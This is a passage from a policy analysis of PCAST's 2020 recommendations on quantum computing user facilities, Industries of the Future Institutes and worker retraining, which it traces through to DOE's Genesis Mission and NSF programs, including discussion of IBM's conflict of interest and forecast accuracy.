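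A national user facility returned to federal plans in 2026. The Department of Energy was still only "exploring" one in its budget request for fiscal 2027, *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*. Then in June Trump ordered an effort to deliver at least one quantum computer powerful enough for scientific discovery to a department site and, "to the extent possible", open it to scientists. The next day the department announced Quantum Genesis, part of the Genesis Mission that Gil directs. Quantum Genesis includes a National Quantum Supercomputing User Facility, which the department's *Energy Department Announces Initiative* (2026) describes as the first of its kind. The facility would offer several types of quantum computer and connect them to the department's supercomputers.

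This is very close to what Gil's subcommittee had proposed six years earlier, but neither Trump's orders nor the department's announcement specified how the government would pay for it, as Zhang (2026) noted in *DOE Launches 'Quantum Genesis' Initiative*. According to AIP, the administration requested $1.2 billion for the department's new Office of AI and Quantum, to cover AI supercomputers and "new efforts" toward useful quantum computing. The money would come from funds that Congress had already provided for hydrogen projects. House appropriators did not fund the office in their bill, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

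The department has since opened a $215 million competition to get the machines built, Bracken (2026) reported in *Energy competition aims to 'maximize' US chances in quantum race*. The competition opened in September, and applicants can win up to $1.5 million each for early milestones. Those that later demonstrate a machine meeting the department's main target will share $100 million, with bonuses for larger machines. The department plans to spend another $45 million on a laboratory to test what the machines can do. As of late 2026, researchers can use commercial quantum computers through existing programs, but the national facility is still a plan.

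### The forecast for quantum hardware

PCAST supported its case by forecasting that quantum processors with more than 1,000 qubits and error rates 100 times lower were likely within three to five years, or between mid-2023 and mid-2025.

The report was right about the number of qubits. Atom Computing, a California company, announced a machine with 1,180 qubits in October 2023, and IBM announced Condor, a chip with 1,121, that December. But IBM said Condor performed about as well as its earlier 433-qubit chip, and it based its next computers on a better chip with only 133 qubits.

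For most uses, a quantum computer's error rate matters more than its number of qubits. On good machines in 2020, an operation linking two qubits went wrong about 1% of the time. At that rate, a calculation with 100 such operations has a 37% chance of finishing without an error (0.99^100). At an error rate of 0.01%, a calculation could run to about 10,000 operations with the same chance of success.

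By mid-2025, no company had built a machine with 1,000 qubits and errors that rare. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Quantum Computing User Forum Abstract Booklet* (2026) lists a keynote talk on Quantinuum's Helios, which has 98 qubits. When the company launched Helios in November 2025, its error rate for two-qubit operations was about 0.08%, roughly twelve times lower than 1%. IonQ, another American company, reached about 0.01% in October 2025, but this was in a laboratory demonstration, a few months after PCAST's window had closed.

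Advances in error correction do not bear out the forecast, which concerned processors with more than 1,000 qubits. Engineers can combine many physical qubits into one "logical" qubit, which detects and corrects errors among its parts. In April 2024 Microsoft and Quantinuum reported logical error rates 800 times lower than the physical ones, but they had only four logical qubits.

The Department of Energy now sets its targets in logical qubits. Condor had already shown that the number of physical qubits is a poor target, and Tanner Crowder, who leads quantum research at the department's Office of Science, told reporters, "Our goal is not to have a bunch of qubits that can't do much." To win a share of the $100 million, a team must demonstrate at least 100 logical qubits, which Gil considers possible as early as 2028. The machine should be able to perform hundreds of millions of operations,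 so it could make only about one error in every few hundred million.

### IBM's interest in the recommendations

Gil ran IBM Research while he chaired the subcommittee, and IBM sold access to quantum computers. A federal program to give scientists access to quantum computers built by industry would bring customers to IBM, or at least users who learned to program on its equipment. Oak Ridge's subscriptions are an example of this.

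The council used some of the same language as IBM. In January 2020 the company's policy group published *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, which called for stricter rules on riskier uses and opposed broad regulation of the technology. In late 2019 Gil and his IBM colleague William Green wrote *The Future of Computing: Bits + Neurons + Qubits*, about combining ordinary computers, AI and quantum computers. PCAST proposed the same combination to speed up scientific discovery. PCAST's call to "at least double" the performance of quantum computers every year also matched a goal that IBM had announced for its own machines in 2019.

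The hardware forecast was also close to IBM's plans. In September 2020, less than three months after the vote, IBM published a schedule that planned its first chip with more than 1,000 qubits for 2023. Gil was in a good position to know what IBM could build, and IBM met that date. But suppliers also use development schedules to help sell their products, and the council was using a similar forecast to argue for public spending.

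However, presidents appoint people like Gil because they know their industries. Few people outside the companies could have judged in 2020 what quantum computers would soon be able to do. Federal ethics rules also generally allow advisory committee members to work on broad policies that affect their employers along with the rest of an industry. The user facilities would have helped IBM's competitors too, and IBM's machines are only some of those available at Oak Ridge.

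The whole council, not Gil alone, approved the report. Whaley, the quantum scientist on his subcommittee, argued at the June meeting that companies, national laboratories and universities needed one another to make progress. Whaley had some stake in the outcome, since the slides list an affiliation with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory as well as the university, and national laboratories were likely hosts for the facilities, though it would be hard to find an expert in the field whose employer had nothing to gain.

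That reply justifies Gil's membership better than it justifies how the council handled his interest. The members adopted the whole report in one voice vote, with no separate vote on the quantum facilities. PCAST recorded no recusal or discussion of IBM's business in its minutes. Gil led the drafting and presented the result. The council could have kept Gil's expertise while asking Whaley to present the quantum proposals and adding a sentence to the report about IBM's stake in them.

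The proposal for user facilities was still reasonable, because scientists needed access to machines that their universities could not afford. Congress and Biden approved a smaller program two years later, after Gil had left the council. IBM has remained involved. StorageReview's *IBM Genesis Mission Award Pairs $50M in Quantum Access* reports that the department selected IBM for a project under the Genesis Mission, and that the company plans to give national laboratories and their partners up to $50 million in access to its quantum computers over five years.

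## The proposed Industries of the Future Institutes and worker retraining

Gil's subcommittee mostly asked for money and equipment, while Sreeram's, which dealt with federal laboratories, wanted a new kind of research organization. The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and universities and companies run nearly all of them under contract. In its slides for the June meeting, PCAST's *New Models of Engagement for National Laboratories* (2020), the subcommittee concluded that these laboratories produced plenty of inventions but had trouble turning them into products at scale.

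In its June 2020 report, PCAST said that agencies divided research money into ever smaller projects and officials were slow to approve partnerships. Companies and laboratories also bargained hard over intellectual property (IP), meaning the patents, software and other rights that come out of joint work. To address these obstacles, PCAST proposed creating new "Industries of the Future Institutes", where government, companies, universities and non-profits would work under simpler rules.

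A cheaper option was to hire more contracting staff and lawyers at the laboratories. Fall had told the members that the laboratories had the legal authority they needed but too few of these staff. If that was right, hiring more might have fixed much of the problem. A new institute would also have needed contracts, and each would have involved more parties.

### Bell Labs and the Alpha Institutes

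The council modeled the institutes on Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, where scientists invented the transistor in 1947. Physicists there worked alongside the engineers who would put their discoveries to use. PCAST argued that such laboratories had disappeared because research, globalization and the path to market had become too risky and complex. Schwarber quotes the council as saying that these were challenges "no one entity could overcome".

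That explanation leaves out how AT&T paid for Bell Labs. The company had a regulated monopoly on most American telephone service, so it could cover research costs from customers' bills and wait decades for results. The laboratory shrank after the government broke up AT&T in 1984. An institute with many partners would have no monopoly revenue to fund it, and any partner could leave when its budget got tight.

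Droegemeier had wanted to revive this kind of laboratory since his first week at OSTP. In February 2019, four days after taking office, he proposed "Alpha Institutes" in a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Thomas reported that universities and colleges would house the institutes, industry and non-profits would provide most of the money, and researchers would work on problems such as space exploration, climate change and medicine. Rush Holt, who ran the AAAS, liked the speech but told the technology news site GeekWire that the idea was "just talk" at the moment.

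### The design of June 2020

By June 2020 the plan was more specific and gave the federal government a much larger role. The Department of Energy would choose the institutes by competition and administer them. Each would work on problems that involved at least two of the five Industries of the Future, and its projects would run from basic research to demonstrations of finished technology. Each would have several hundred to a few thousand researchers, according to Schwarber.

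The upper end of that range is the size of a large national laboratory. The subcommittee's slides don't include a cost estimate. National laboratories spend very roughly $300,000 a year per employee, so an institute of 1,000 people might cost $300 million a year, compared with about $4 million for an NSF AI institute.

PCAST also wanted to use the tax breaks in Opportunity Zones to attract partners and help local economies. Opportunity Zones are low-income areas, designated under the 2017 tax law, where investors can reduce their capital gains taxes. The tax break could help a developer put up a building, but it does little for a university or a government laboratory, which pays no capital gains tax. A region's scientists and equipment are also not necessarily in its poorest areas.

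Under PCAST's proposed rule for intellectual property (IP), a company that paid the full cost of a project would set the terms, and a company that paid part of it would negotiate them. This changed little for companies that paid the full cost, since they could usually own the resulting inventions at national laboratories already. Most of the institutes' work would require negotiation, because their purpose was to share costs. Companies would therefore still face the difficult bargaining over IP that they faced before, though PCAST hoped to test better terms.

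### The two flagships

PCAST suggested starting with two institutes. One would apply AI to biotechnology to understand how diseases spread, find drugs and vaccines faster and protect the natural environment. The slides put more emphasis on basic biology and how a better understanding of what happens inside cells would support work on new therapies, food supplies and defenses against biological threats.

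The other would apply AI to manufacturing. Its researchers would work on generative design, in which an engineer enters the requirements for a part, such as the load it must bear and its maximum weight, and software proposes many shapes that meet them. They would also develop "digital twins", simulations of a factory that managers can use to predict breakdowns or test changes. PCAST hoped to extend the twins to whole supply chains and combine them with 3D printing, so that a "Factory of the Future" could make replacement parts on the spot.

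This was a sensible subject for a subcommittee that included executives from Dow and HP. Both companies run large manufacturing operations, and HP also sells industrial 3D printers.

### The Accelerated Discovery Workflow

The institutes were also to pilot a method from the AI chapter, the Accelerated Discovery Workflow. PCAST expected it to make scientific discovery ten times faster. It has four steps, which are easiest to follow with an example, such as the search for a better battery material:

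1. **Search:** AI reads papers and patents, collects what is known about existing materials and finds gaps.
2. **Simulation:** conventional or quantum computers estimate how candidate materials would behave, and AI selects the calculations worth running.
3. **Generation:** a model trained on those results proposes materials that nobody has made.
4. **Experiment:** AI plans laboratory tests of the best candidates, robots carry out as much of the work as they can, and the results improve the next round.

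PCAST thought the method could revive the Materials Genome Initiative, a program begun under Obama to speed up the development of new materials.

Each step is plausible, but a tenfold overall gain is hard because the slowest step limits the rest. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose that search, simulation and design take 80% of a project's time and AI makes them instantaneous. The project is then only five times faster, since the remaining 20% takes as long as before. To make it ten times faster, AI would have to eliminate 90% of the time, or speed up the experiments as well. That may be possible for a battery material, but it is much less likely for a drug, which has to go through years of trials in patients.

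Another difficulty is that automated laboratories can produce mistakes quickly, and people still have to check the results. In an early test in 2023, researchers at the Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic "A-Lab" had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, using computed predictions and recipes learned from published papers. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, the software had analyzed the measurements incorrectly, and many of the products were known compounds.

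### The second version

The council returned to the institutes in a second report, which it approved unanimously on December 18, 2020, and dated January 2021. Mayer and Grejner-Brzezinska presented the report with slides, PCAST's *Industries of the Future Institutes* (2020), that show how far the plan had moved back toward Droegemeier's original idea.

| | Alpha Institutes, February 2019 | June 2020 | December 2020 |
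|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | Based at universities and colleges | Administered by the Department of Energy | Limited liability companies, with a national office to connect them |
| Money | Mostly from industry and non-profits | Public-private partnerships | Seed money from several agencies, then mostly from partners |
| Subjects | Challenges such as space, climate change and medicine | Two or more Industries of the Future | Two or more Industries of the Future |
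| Next step | None given | A federal policy "in the near term" | Consultation |

The owners of a limited liability company, or LLC, can decide by contract how to share control, costs and income. PCAST liked this flexibility because an institute might earn license fees and want to return some of them to its partners. The arrangement was not entirely new, since an LLC called UT-Battelle, for example, already ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, though under a federal contract and with mostly federal money.

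PCAST also wanted every sector to have a balanced, ideally equal, role in overseeing each institute. That could have been difficult for the government, because a federal agency generally needs specific permission from Congress to set up a corporation. Agencies could more easily have given grants to an LLC that others owned, but then they would not have been equal partners.

Funding was a bigger weakness. PCAST justified the institutes partly by the need for basic research, which it called high-risk because nobody knows in advance how it will be used. Companies underfund basic research for the same reason, yet PCAST expected partners outside the federal government to pay for most of the work in the long run. This arrangement was likely to shift the institutes' research toward their partners' next products.

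The government had already tried something similar. Under Obama, agencies began setting up manufacturing institutes with about five years of federal money, matched by partners, and expected them to support themselves afterwards. Many could not, and in December 2019, a year before PCAST's vote, Congress changed the law to let agencies renew the funding.

Under the December plan, each institute would use a master intellectual property agreement so that partners would not have to negotiate every agreement from scratch. A neutral party could manage data that companies wanted to keep from competitors. PCAST's subcommittee of students and early-career researchers contributed a section on mentoring. Emily Rinko, one of its members, told the meeting that mentors needed protected time for mentoring and that trainees should be able to choose their own mentors, according to PCAST's minutes.

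In June the subcommittee had asked for a federal policy to set up the institutes. The December slides, presented with 33 days left in Trump's term, proposed only to gather opinions through town halls, meetings with scientific associations and a "possible" request for public comment. They named no lead agency and no amount of funding. Members could hardly have committed the next administration to anything, but they could have given it a draft bill or a budget for one pilot institute to adopt.

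No agency appears to have funded an Industries of the Future Institute. The Biden administration had its own plans for connecting research with industry, the largest of which went through NSF.

### NSF's technology directorate

Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, spoke at the same December meeting. He wanted to develop "incubating entities, akin to Bell Labs, in every region" and had created a post in his office to advise on turning research into products. In March 2022 NSF opened a Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, its first new directorate in more than 30 years. Congress wrote the directorate into law that August.

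The directorate's Regional Innovation Engines have some of the features PCAST wanted. In each engine, universities, companies, non-profits and local governments work together on a technology that suits their region, with up to $160 million in funding over ten years. NSF chose the first ten in January 2024. But the engines are coalitions of existing organizations and do not bring hundreds of researchers together in one place.

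In May 2020, Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young introduced a bill to create a technology directorate at NSF. PCAST's first report came out a month later, so the council was probably not the source of the idea.

NSF came closer to independent institutes in December 2025, when it announced Tech Labs, a program to support teams of scientists working outside the usual university grants. The Good Science Project, a non-profit that campaigns to reform research funding, welcomed it as the first federal effort to promote new kinds of research organization. The group lists a proposal called "Bell Labs X" among the program's precursors, but not PCAST's institutes.

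### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission more closely resembles the four-step workflow. In his executive order of November 24, 2025, Trump told the Department of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform" combining supercomputers, federal scientific data, simulations and AI models trained for particular sciences. AI agents would use it to explore designs and assess experiments, and robotic laboratories would carry out some of those experiments. The order's six priority fields include three of PCAST's five industries: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology and quantum information science. The order also calls for standard partnership agreements and clear rules on who owns inventions.

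Gil leads the mission and oversaw the AI chapter in 2020, so he very likely had the earlier workflow in mind. But the department had other sources for the same idea. More than 1,000 people attended meetings its laboratories held in 2019 on AI in science, and the laboratories' February 2020 report covered simulation, AI-designed materials and automated experiments. PCAST published its version four months later.

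Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the stated goal of Genesis is to double American scientific productivity within a decade. That is about 7% a year. The goal is smaller than PCAST's tenfold speed-up, but it applies to all of American science rather than to one research process. Scientific productivity has no agreed measure, so it may be impossible to tell whether the mission has succeeded.

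The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions by its first anniversary. The department selected the last 18 in October, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is now the department's usual term for AI. In one project, Brookhaven National Laboratory and its partners plan to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in 24 hours. In another, Idaho National Laboratory leads 32 partners who will use AI to design, license, build and run nuclear plants. The department has also switched on Lux, the mission's first supercomputer.

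Companies and other partners had promised AI tools and computing worth $2.5 billion. Such figures depend heavily on how donors price their own services, and laboratories cannot use cloud credits to pay salaries.

Genesis does little about the complaint that agencies split research money into small projects. The department offered $293 million in its main funding competition, which drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. If it spent all $293 million on the 297 projects, they would average just under $1 million each. Many are short first-phase projects, and the department can give the best ones more money later, but this is a large conventional grant program. Sreeram's subcommittee, by contrast, wanted researchers from different sectors to work in the same building for years.

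According to Zhang, Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis. But even without a formal transfer, spending on Genesis from a fixed research budget leaves less for other work, such as physics grants unrelated to AI.

### Retraining boards and certificates

PCAST expected its institutes to retrain local workers, but its main workforce proposals came from Bessant's subcommittee in June 2020. These focused on people already in the country who had no technical background.

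The first was for NSF to fund 50 "STEM Retraining Boards" with up to $1 million each. Employers, colleges and other local organizations would use the boards to direct people to courses, certificates and jobs. PCAST hoped that by 2025 the boards would bring "millions of Americans" into the Industries of the Future and other technical work.

The budget could not have paid to train two million people. Fifty grants of $1 million come to $50 million, or $25 a person. That might pay for a website and some advice, but not for a course in machine maintenance or programming. The boards would have needed far more money from employers, states or existing training programs.

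PCAST also proposed "universal" certificates based on skills, which employers across an industry would recognize. The government would help pay for them, with matching money from companies and universities. PCAST wanted certified workers to make up half of new hires for suitable jobs by 2025. The proposal addressed a real problem, since employers often ask for a degree when the job needs only particular skills, and they describe the same job in different ways. But a certificate is valuable only if employers trust it, and PCAST could not make them trust it. It would also have been difficult to tell whether the target had been met without first agreeing on which jobs were suitable.

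NSF does not appear to have created the boards, and no universal certificate followed. The closest program is probably ExLENT, which NSF started in 2022 to give people, including those who want to change careers, practical experience in emerging technologies. Its grants are also limited to $1 million. The first round, in 2023, gave 27 teams a total of $18.8 million. NSF expected those teams to train people directly rather than act as regional boards.

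Skills-based hiring made more progress inside the government. Four days before PCAST's vote, Trump ordered federal agencies to rely less on degrees and more on tests of ability in hiring. Congress put similar rules into law in December 2024. These measures apply only to federal jobs, and the order came too early for PCAST to have prompted it.

The council wanted NSF to have enough money to offer a graduate fellowship to every computer science undergraduate with grades above a set level. Panchanathan told the December meeting that he also hoped to fund more fellows each year. NSF offered about 2,000 of these fellowships across all sciences in 2020. In 2025 it offered 1,500, including 500 added to an initial list of 1,000.
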